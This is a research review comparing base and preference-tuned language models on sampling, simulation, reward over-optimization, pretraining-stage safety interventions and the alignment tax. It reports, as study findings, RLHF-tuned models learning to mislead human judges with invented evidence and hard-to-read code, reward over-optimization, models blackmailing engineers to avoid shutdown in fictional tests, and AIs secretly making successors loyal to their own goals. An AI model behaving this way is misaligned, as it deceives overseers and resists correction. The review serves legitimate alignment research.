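A tuned model can describe a distribution correctly and still fail to sample from it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 calls, but gave the right percentages when asked to describe the same distribution. They then gave it 100 survey questions and descriptions of 100 people. When they repeated some of the questions 50 times for the same described person, 57% of the person-and-question pairs got the same answer every time. Adding up the simulated people's answers gave an error of 0.46, while asking once for the percentages gave an error of 0.22. The three base models they tested were also unreliable at sampling from a given distribution, and all three failed on both of the targets with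 five unequal options.

Untuned models can also be better at predicting people's answers to questions that divide them. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, pooled 20 data sets of human answers, from opinion polls to moral dilemmas, and scored models' predictions on a scale where 0 is an even guess across the possible answers and 100 is a perfect match. They used the method that suited each kind of model, reading the base models' token probabilities directly and asking the tuned models for percentages. Among models with more than 10 billion parameters, the tuned ones generally scored higher. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, scored 13.3 before tuning and 27.6 after. But across 13 pairs of models, tuning added up to 40 points where almost everyone gave the same answer and lowered scores on the questions that divided people most.

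The strongest result for base models is that they predict people's choices in repeated interactions better than tuned models do. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, used 120 pairs of base and tuned models to predict 10,050 real decisions in bargaining, negotiation, persuasion and repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma. They compared the probability each model gave to a decision with what the person did. The base model's predictions matched people's choices better in 213 of 235 comparisons. Base models still won about five times as often as tuned ones when both received the same plain text or the same chat format, so the format of the prompt does not explain the result. Telling the models to predict what a human would do did not help the tuned ones catch up.

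Tuned models predicted people's choices better when the players had no shared history. They won by about four to one on games played only once and by about two to one on choices between lotteries, and they also won in the first round of repeated games. Shapira and colleagues argue that tuning pushes predictions towards what people ought to do, which works until players hold grudges or return favours. Their results fit this explanation, but the paper's ratios count only how often each kind of model won, not by how much, and the 120 pairs of models come from only 23 families, so many are closely related.

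### Taking on someone else's view

A tuned model's habits would matter less if a user could easily override them. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, tested this by giving models a series of examples, such as one person's answers to earlier survey questions, and asking for the next. They compared base and tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, using whichever of three prompt formats worked best for the tuned models. The tuned version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. Two of those 7 involved predicting which chatbot answer a person would prefer, which is close to what preference training teaches. The tuned models used examples well on eight tests of general ability, so the problem seems specific to examples that conflict with what the model would otherwise say.

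In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) deliberately produced the same kind of loss. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as one that puts the individual first and one that puts the group first, and trained copies of a model to choose the same side every time. They then told each copy which side to take. Llama 3.1 followed the instructions for both sides on 88% of new questions before training, but on only 0.9% after SFT. Its ability to identify which answer expressed which view also fell, from 76% to 11%, which suggests that it mostly failed to recognise the other side's answer rather than simply refusing to give it. DPO and RLHF also weakened the models' response to instructions, and a weaker KL penalty made this effect stronger.

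Those figures overstate what an ordinary user would notice. When the researchers took away the two options and let the model write freely, it could still argue for the side it had been trained against. On a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the requested side, its average fell from 6.3 to 5.1. A little extra training on matching answers to views also partly reversed the damage, bringing both abilities back above 90%, although that training was worded similarly to the test. The experiment shows how a one-sided signal can cause this loss, but because chat models learn from many values at once, it doesn't measure how much of the loss occurs in the models people use.

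### Which tasks survive the replies

One reply is that a chat model can use a tool. West and Potts accept that this works for random numbers, since any programming language can supply them. The model has to use a real tool, because when Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o work through a sampling procedure in writing, it still made up the random number itself and failed. A tool also works for rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek, where the best strategy is known and a program can choose the move. For surveys with fixed options, the tuned model can estimate the percentages and a program can draw from them. But a tool helps much less with free text, because nobody can list every possible poem or interview answer with its probability.

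Another objection is that base models are hard to direct, and the researchers who favour them ran into this themselves. West and Potts often had to set the task up as a text to continue, and they discarded poems of the wrong length. Shapira and colleagues had to drop the prompts in plain conversational language because, with those prompts, the base models gave little probability to any valid decision. A research team does this work once for thousands of answers, while someone who wants a single email would have to do it every time. The objection is also weaker when the user can supply examples, since Sorensen and colleagues found that base models often follow examples better than tuned models do.

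Few people need a simulated survey or an unpredictable opponent, but many want help with writing. More than half of the requests from InstructGPT's customers were for open-ended writing or brainstorming. Labelers preferred the tuned model for these requests too, but they judged one answer at a time. People who will read twenty drafts and keep the strangest good one have the most to gain from a base model.

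The case for untuned models covers four kinds of work: original writing, simulating people who speak in their own words, predicting how people behave over repeated interactions, and imitating a particular person from examples. The evidence is weakest for writing, where it comes from four topics, and strongest for repeated interactions. All the comparisons use open models because the leading developers do not release their base models. Grief-Albert and colleagues note that nobody outside those companies can tell whether the gap between untuned and tuned models persists in the largest ones.

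Models tuned in a different way may imitate examples about as well as untuned ones. Sorensen and colleagues trained base models on dozens of data sets in which many answers are valid, such as individual people's opinions. On new multiple-choice tasks, the resulting models were as accurate as the base models in 10 of 15 comparisons, better in 3 and worse in 2. The training included no ordinary chat instruction, so the results do not show that one model can be both a good assistant and a good mimic.

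## The case that tuned models only look more useful

Critics accept that people prefer tuned models, but doubt that this is good evidence of usefulness. Developers reward answers that raters approve of, and raters miss errors, so the critics conclude that the model learns to convince people rather than to be right. The essay *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem* puts the view strongly, arguing that people cannot give good enough feedback fast enough and that RLHF covers up a model's faults.

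The argument has four premises:

1. Training makes an answer more likely if it earns a high score, and the score reflects what raters approved of. This is true by construction.
2. Raters approve of some wrong answers. This is an empirical claim, but few people dispute it. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for instance, often chose answers with broken links.
3. Raters' mistakes follow patterns that a model can learn, such as trusting an answer because it is long, agrees with them or quotes a source. This is empirical too, and it matters because random mistakes would largely average out.
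4. Convincing raters is easier than being right. This is also empirical, and the answer probably varies with the task and with what raters are able to check.

If all four hold, approval will rise faster than quality, and it may keep rising while quality falls.

### When the score rises and quality falls

A tuned model can exploit a reward model's errors without fooling anyone who reads its answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect, called reward over-optimization, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. They trained smaller reward models on about 90,000 of this "gold" model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimized answers for a smaller model's score and tracked how the gold model's score changed.

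The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. This happened with reinforcement learning and also with best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. For best-of-n, the gold score followed a simple formula:

gold score = d × (α − β × d), where d = √KL

Here d is the distance from the starting model, α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimization lowers it. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when the reward model picks from about 1,400 answers and falls to 1.16 when it picks from 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets, and the curve also rises and then falls.

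Ordinary random error would not produce that fall. Suppose a smaller model's score were the gold score plus normally distributed noise, and the gold score and the noise had equal variance. Half of any apparent gain would then be real, so more optimization would still help. Because the gold score fell, the smaller models must have had some other kind of error, perhaps one that grows as answers become less like those they were trained on.

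Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The KL penalty is supposed to prevent over-optimization, but in these experiments it worked no better than stopping training early. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. In their simplified model of tuning, the gain in true quality over the starting model has a ceiling:

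gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, σ is how much answers vary in quality, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once data is the limiting factor, adding more helps slowly. If p is 1, increasing M from 1,000 to a million raises the ceiling by only 38%. The developer risks over-optimization by letting the model move further from its starting point than the data supports. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best gain closely followed the predicted square root of a logarithm, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well.

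Both studies used simulated raters, but Anthropic ran a related test with real human comparisons while developing its 2022 assistant. It split the comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, tuned chat models against one reward model and scored them with both. The two reward models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used for tuning gave higher scores. The test may understate the problem, because both reward models learned from the same pool of raters and could have picked up the same mistakes. When crowdworkers compared successive versions of the final assistant, they saw less improvement than the reward model had predicted, partly because their conversations differed from the ones used in training.

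This evidence shows that reward models predict raters' judgments imperfectly, so developers need to check results with people, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises. But checking will not help if those people make the same mistakes as the reward models.

### Whether people are fooled too

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, put this to the test with human judges. They used two tasks with known right answers:

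- **Question answering:** The model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage, about 5,000 tokens on average, and argued for its choice. The 35 judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right.
- **Programming:** The model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

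The researchers started from 7-billion-parameter models that had already been through SFT, so the comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. For question answering, they tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. In a pilot study, judges had typically written two or three simple tests per program.

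Judges did not know which model had produced an answer, and they earned more for correct decisions. These were the results on 250 questions per task:

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Judges' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

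True accuracy barely changed, and it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after tuning, so it shows that the wrong answers became more convincing.

The judges did not become careless. They used the full three minutes for both models' arguments and spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs. The tuned model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. Its incorrect programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. In one case, its program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of them but failed the judge's first test.

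### The challenge to that result

*The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how rewards shape models' behaviour, cites these results as evidence of a "performance illusion" in standard RLHF. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the question-answering setup was far from standard.

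During training, the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the model usually could not work out the right answer. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could not recognise a right answer either. Wen and colleagues' model scored about 52% before reinforcement learning and about 50% after it, where guessing would score 50%. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

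They then gave the full passage to both the model and the general reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the passage therefore explains most of the improvement, but the fall in the original experiment must also have depended on the older model or the prompt.

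Wen and colleagues used a poorly informed reward model and hid most of the passage from the model that had to answer. They told their critics that both limits were part of the design, since people with little time cannot check a long source either. That is a reasonable defence of the first limit but a weaker defence of the second, and the original paper mentioned neither.

The challenge does not refute the whole case. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether their more accurate model's remaining mistakes were also more convincing. They retrained only the version with the general reward. In the programming task, they found that the experiment's code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but they did not rerun the training. They also accept that training on human feedback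 creates an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that the original experiments show how often ordinary RLHF leads models to do so.

The programming result is now the stronger half of the study, although it relies on only ten judges. It is also odd evidence against human feedback, because the reward came from running tests, not from people's preferences.

### What general preferences leave out

Even raters who make few mistakes may not reward every quality that a user needs. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tuned four models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's public data about helpful and harmless answers. Each model had SFT on the preferred answers, followed by either PPO or DPO. Compared with the untuned models, the average results were:

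| Quality | What the researchers measured | Change | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Most offensive of five continuations | No clear change | None |
| Bias | Agreement with stereotypes | Worse: agreement up 150% | SFT |
| Ethics | Immoral acts the model failed to call wrong | Better: from 57% to about 39% | SFT, then PPO or DPO |
| Truthfulness | Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions | Worse: down 25% | SFT |
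| Privacy | Revealing details the user had asked it to protect | Worse: leaks up 12% | PPO or DPO |

The results show that training on general preferences does not reliably improve these qualities. They are weaker evidence of rater error, because SFT caused most of the damage to truthfulness and most of the rise in bias. A greater tendency to say yes may also explain some of the changes. The bias test counted how often a model said yes to a stereotype, and the ethics test asked whether acts were immoral, and all of them were. A model that had learned to say yes more often would therefore look both more biased and more ethical. Li and colleagues suggest that a greater tendency to agree with users explains the bias result.

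They expect similar trends in larger models, but Anthropic's earlier results suggest the opposite for truthfulness. RLHF raised its large models' TruthfulQA scores, and the benefit grew with model size. Anthropic had told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful.

### Better raters, fresh feedback and checks

Defenders of preference training can reply that developers should give raters what they need to spot errors. Chandna and colleagues' experiment supports this, since accuracy rose sharply once the reward model, like the model it was scoring, could see the passage. Wen and colleagues also call for giving human judges more help, such as AI-written critiques, automatically generated tests and debates between models, but note that researchers had mostly not tried these methods on subtle, misleading errors.

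Another remedy is to collect new comparisons as the model changes, so that the reward model learns from the kind of answers it now has to score. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds. Over-optimization generally declined with each round, and training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. But the gains shrank after three rounds for most methods, and some over-optimization remained after four. The experiment used a 410-million-parameter chat model and simulated raters, so while it shows that fresh feedback can correct a reward model's errors, it can't show what happens when the raters themselves are wrong.

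Developers can also reward answers that pass a check instead of relying on approval. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, or programs that passed every test in the benchmark, accuracy improved and the models misled judges much less. On the question-answering task, the arguments also became less convincing, because the reward did not encourage good explanations.

Preference training can improve real skill without such a check. For example, DPO improved Olmo 3's performance in mathematics, programming and logic. The claim that tuned models *only* look more useful is therefore too strong, even if some of their apparent improvement is an illusion.

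Automatic checks also miss errors. The programs that fooled Wen and colleagues' judges came from a model rewarded for passing two easy tests. That reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the judges' verdicts, compared with 0.49 for true correctness. The automatic check had the same weakness as a hurried human reviewer, and the model exploited it in the same way.

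## The case that a fix after pretraining comes too late

Other critics object to the timing of preference training, regardless of who judges the answers. They make two claims, which people often combine. The first is that late tuning changes only how a model answers, so a simpler method would be enough. The second is that developers should shape behaviour during pretraining, because later tuning can only hide what the model has learned. These claims support different conclusions, because if a good chat model needs only a small adjustment, developers have a reason to leave it until the end.

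### Chat behaviour from a few examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the first claim its usual name, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which format to use with people. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough for tuning. The researchers trained LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts and answers, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Most of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for stories, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves.

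Crowdworkers compared the result, LIMA, with chat models from April 2023 on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as that of OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard and 43% against GPT-4. These figures include ties, so the crowdworkers preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time.

LIMA showed that careful SFT could match an early RLHF product on people's preferences, but it still relied on human judgements to choose much of its training data. The researchers took Stack Exchange answers that readers had scored highly, and picked stories from among the most upvoted on Reddit. A small training set also covers a limited range of requests. With 13 training examples about harmful or toxic requests, LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

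Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, went further by working without changing the model's weights. They first took answers from a tuned model and checked how the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. For Llama 2 7B, the base model ranked the tuned model's token first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that differed mostly concerned style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry".

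These percentages understate the effect of tuning. An answer of 250 tokens would still contain about 56 that the base model would not have ranked first. The method also has the base model continue from the tuned model's opening. If that opening is an apology and a refusal, the base model will probably keep refusing, and the later tokens are then counted as unchanged.

Lin and colleagues next wrote a prompt called URIAL to make a base model behave like an assistant. It contains a general description of the assistant and three worked examples, 1,011 tokens in all. GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 ordinary requests, and ChatGPT scored 200 more for safety, on scales from 1 to 5. The base Llama 2 70B averaged 3.33 with a plain template and 4.74 with URIAL, slightly above the 4.67 of Meta's RLHF version. The base Mistral 7B with URIAL also scored higher than an SFT version of the model, by 4.63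 to 4.44. For the weaker Llama 2 7B, the RLHF version scored higher than the base model with URIAL, by 4.47 to 4.33.

By 2023 a good prompt could make a strong base model answer like an assistant, which an hour of prompt writing had not achieved with GPT-3. But Lin and colleagues wrote their prompt's examples with an engaging opening, a numbered list and a closing summary because ChatGPT and similar models answered that way, presumably as a result of human feedback. The models that judged the answers had also been tuned. Lin and colleagues found that the open models, including those using URIAL, remained weak at code and mathematics, and they accepted that such tasks may still need tuning.

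### How much has to change

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, tried to measure the change that tuning makes inside Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers. Chaudhury used activation patching, which copies one layer's internal values from the tuned model into the base model while both read the same text, and measured how far this moved the base model towards the answer that people preferred. Across 80 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public data, the effect was concentrated in the middle layers, above all layer 8. Copying just four directions of variation in a neighbouring layer had nearly the same effect as copying that whole layer.

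This is thin evidence from one pair of models. A second analysis also picked out layer 8, but with a negative coefficient: larger changes there went with smaller gains, which is hard to reconcile with the main finding. The paper describes the tuned model as supervised in its text but as a DPO model in a figure caption, so it can't show which kind of tuning acts at that layer. A change confined to one layer also need not be minor, since every later layer works from the altered values. The experiment only compared the probabilities of ready-made answers and didn't have the models write any, so it provides no evidence on whether tuning made the model more useful.

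In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) froze a model's weights, trained small controllers that adjust its internal values at a few points, and tested the resulting behaviour. The controllers had only 256 to 16,384 adjustable numbers but were competitive with DPO on three tasks: answering from a supplied text that contradicts what the model remembers, writing film reviews with a chosen sentiment, and summarising posts. However, the models had already had SFT or other instruction tuning, and the DPO models in the comparison had different training data and computing budgets. The results suggest that the preference step can be small once a model follows instructions, at least for a narrow goal.

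The most careful version of the hypothesis comes from Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They replace the vague word "superficial" with a length:

complexity of a task at score δ, given a model = length of the shortest program that uses the model and scores at least δ

The program may contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of changes to the weights. If a short program turns a poor score into a good one, the model must already have contained most of what the task requires. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers tried many and reported the shortest they found for each score, which is an upper limit on the true minimum length.

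Before adaptation, the three base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. One of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, each model reached its best score with a program of a little over a megabyte.

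Post-training made such programs almost unnecessary. The base version of Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best GSM8K score and one of about 3 megabytes for IFEval. For the post-trained version, anything beyond about one kilobyte made little difference. But post-training seems to have done more than make existing abilities easier to access, because it also raised the best score achieved with a program of any length. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, that score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K. Some of the improvement may come from practice on the same kind of question, since the post-training data included the training sets for both tests. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of preference training from that of the rest of post-training.

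A short program can still be hard to find, just as the combination of a safe is short but hard to guess. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the length of the finished program. Finding it took training data and many trials for each task, which is work that post-training spares users.

The claim that tuning changes "only the manner" is false if manner means tone and layout, since preference training improved Olmo 3's mathematics. If manner also includes how reliably a model uses an ability it already has, the claim may well be true of light tuning, but then manner is a large part of what makes a model useful.

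### Filtering, rewriting and tagging

The second claim depends on having a way to get preferences into pretraining, where a model learns from text that nobody wrote for it. Developers can filter out text that they don't want the model to imitate, rewrite it to change the treatment but keep the subject, or keep it and tag it so that the model learns what bad text looks like without producing it by default. People cannot read billions of documents, so each method uses an automatic scorer in their place.

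*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared five such methods on models with 124 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2. The goals were less offensive text, less personal information, and Python code that follows a standard style guide. Tagging worked best overall. The researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of code, depending on its score, and trained the model to predict markers and text together. The model learned to write both kinds, and a "good" marker at the start made it write the good kind.

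Tagging cut the average offensiveness score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It also did better than ordinary pretraining followed by training on the same feedback. The score for personal information was 0.0013 with tags throughout, 0.0018 when feedback began halfway through the training data, and 0.0023 when it came only in the last tenth. Developers usually devote a much smaller share of training to tuning, so the disadvantage of adding feedback late could be larger for them.

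Tagged models matched ordinary ones on language tests but solved fewer programming problems. Filtering did well on behaviour, but of all the methods, it left the model's writing least like that of a much stronger model on two of the three goals. The researchers took this as a sign of lost ability.

"Human preferences" is too broad a term for what these models learned, because the scorers were a classifier for offensive comments, a detector of names and numbers, and a style checker. The same scorers then graded the results. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty after pretraining, but left it out because they could not get it to work as well as supervised tuning. The study therefore shows that early feedback beat late supervised training on three narrow goals, but it did not test early feedback against RLHF as chat developers practise it.

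### Safety pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied all three methods to models with 1.7 billion parameters. A classifier rated web pages for harm. The researchers kept the safest pages, had another model rewrite the moderately harmful ones, and turned the worst into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why. They also created articles that teach the moral point of those dialogues, and added warning tags to harmful text.

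Before any tuning, the ordinary model went along with 44% of harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained one with 11%. Both then had the same kind of instruction and safety tuning, after which they almost never complied, so the early work made no visible difference at that point. Shallow tuning may be less robust, however: after further training for an unrelated purpose, the rates of harmful answers moved apart again. The researchers used this last measurement to see what each kind of text had contributed:

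| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags | about 8% |

Filtering harmful material out of the training data alone made the model worse, probably because it had never seen such material and had not learned how to respond to it. That counts against the simplest case for early intervention, that cleaning the data is enough to produce a well-behaved model.

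On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the full method did about as well as ordinary pretraining. The paper's introduction mentions a modest increase in needless refusals, but its results on 300 harmless but suspicious-sounding requests show none. Rewriting may also lose facts that the standard tests do not cover. In one example, a caption to a postcard of a lynching became a conversation between a parent and a child. The original gives the town and the year, but the paper prints only the opening of the new version, which gives neither.

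Starting safety measures earlier in pretraining is not always better. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared starting the same measures at the beginning of pretraining, after 20% of it and after 60%. With ordinary text generation, the later starts often produced the most robust models. Starting at the beginning worked best when the model also steered itself away from unsafe text as it wrote.

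### Documents about well-behaved AI

A base model has read a good deal about AI, much of it about machines that deceive or rebel. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether it learns to expect such behaviour of itself. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. Some models got extra synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well or badly. The test was a set of 4,174 questions with two options. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. The untuned models chose the bad option this often:

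| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Again, adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. The second column matters more, because the researchers had generated thousands of documents for each question in the first column. All the models then went through identical SFT and DPO. When prompted to behave well, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

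That gap probably understates what late tuning can do. The safety examples in the SFT and DPO data dealt mainly with misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, and rarely covered the deception and power-seeking in the questions. Picking one of two options is also very different from acting in a real situation. The average over seven ability tests fell from 49% to 45%, with drops of 11 points on two of them, though the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the training and see how much of the decline was due to chance.

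Timing mattered less than one would expect from the argument for early intervention. When Tice and colleagues added the good documents only in the last 1% of base-model training, the finished model chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they added them throughout. The average ability score fell by only two points. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit by training an existing base model a little further.

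Companies have since tried this intermediate step, known as alignment midtraining. Anthropic trained models on 41 million tokens about how they should behave and why, then fine-tuned them on 1,250 to 80,000 examples. With every number of examples, the combination reduced harmful actions in agent tests more than fine-tuning alone. OpenAI's results were less encouraging. According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects tended to fade as models learned to reason, and that the more realistic chat and agent tests showed no clear improvement.

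### What late tuning still has to do

Defenders of late tuning first point to the cost of pretraining. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours of high-end chip time, even though their models were far smaller than commercial ones. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that pretraining is often the most computationally demanding stage, and that its data is very hard to curate because it is so large and covers so many languages. Tuning costs more now than it did for InstructGPT, but a team can still redo it without repeating pretraining, as Anthropic did roughly weekly in 2022.

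Speed matters because developers discover many faults only after pretraining. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's checks found this kind of behaviour while Claude 4 was in training. Developers cannot filter or tag pretraining text for a fault that nobody has seen yet, and few would pretrain a model again for each new one.

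Late training can also change a model more than the word "superficial" suggests. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded OpenAI models for good conduct in realistic scenarios. Behaviour improved on dozens of tests, including some in areas the training had not covered, and the improvement persisted under pressure.

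None of the pretraining results removes the need for tuning. Korbak and colleagues' models wrote less offensive text, but nobody had trained them to answer questions. Maini and colleagues and Tice and colleagues tuned all their chat models in the usual way, and Tice and colleagues call their method a complement to post-training. URIAL comes closest to doing without tuning, but it changes nothing in pretraining. The studies of early training also focus on harm, while most of what people want from an assistant, such as a clear answer of the right length, depends on the request.

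Baines and colleagues directly tested what happens when early and late training conflict. They gave GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, 190 million tokens of midtraining that included documents about a fictional charter for assigning crews to trading ships. They then tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the two later required different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheaper crew cut this to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as readily as before.

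Late examples could also teach rules without help from earlier training. After tuning that demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses, a model that had never read the charter followed those five as well as one that had. Midtraining helped with the two clauses that tuning left out, raising compliance from 19% to 53%. The researchers tested only one invented task and ran most versions once. But if larger systems behave similarly, early training is most useful for situations that the tuning data misses, and a small mistake in that data can undo the effect of early training.

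## Whether tuning costs knowledge, skill or calibration

Tuning can weaken abilities that a model gained in pretraining. Researchers usually measure this part of the alignment tax by subtracting one test score from another:

alignment tax = score before tuning − score after tuning

A positive number means the model got worse, and a negative one means it got better. The result depends heavily on the tests, the prompts, how the answers are marked and which model counts as "before".

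### How a test can create or hide a loss

Prompts matter most when one of the two models is a base model, which may not answer a bare question (a zero-shot prompt) at all. Adding several solved examples (a few-shot prompt) gives the base model a pattern to continue and may remove much of its apparent disadvantage.

Other test formats put the tuned model at a disadvantage. Bai and colleagues tried to measure gender bias by having models complete sentences such as "The CEO was a". Their RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as the untuned ones to continue with a gendered word, so they expected the measurement to be mostly noise. Any test that fixes the form of the answer can have this problem, because tuning narrows the range of what a model is likely to write.

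Strict marking can make a model appear to lose accuracy when it hasn't. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) had a tuned model extract details from company filings. Partway through training, its accuracy appeared to fall to 61.6%, but it was 98.8% once the marking treated "Item 1" and "1" as the same section.

The starting point also varies between studies. The InstructGPT team compared its models with GPT-3, a base model, while Yuan started from a model that had already been through SFT. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave finished chat models further safety training. A small loss in that last kind of study doesn't show how much loss the earlier tuning caused.

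### What the early chat models lost

InstructGPT provided the best-known early evidence of a tax. These are few-shot scores for the 175-billion-parameter models:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning and sums about a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French–English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
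| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The RLHF models started from a slightly different SFT model than the one in the table, so the differences between columns only approximate the effect of each training stage. Even so, most of the decline in SQuAD and DROP scores seems to have come from reinforcement learning, while SFT had already lowered the HellaSwag score.

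The last column shows the version OpenAI called InstructGPT. Mixing in pretraining text reversed the losses on SQuAD and HellaSwag and much of the loss on the other two tests. InstructGPT did much better than GPT-3 on some tests. On RTE, where the model judges whether a conclusion follows from a passage, it scored 76.5 to GPT-3's 61.4. The average tax therefore depends on which tests are included.

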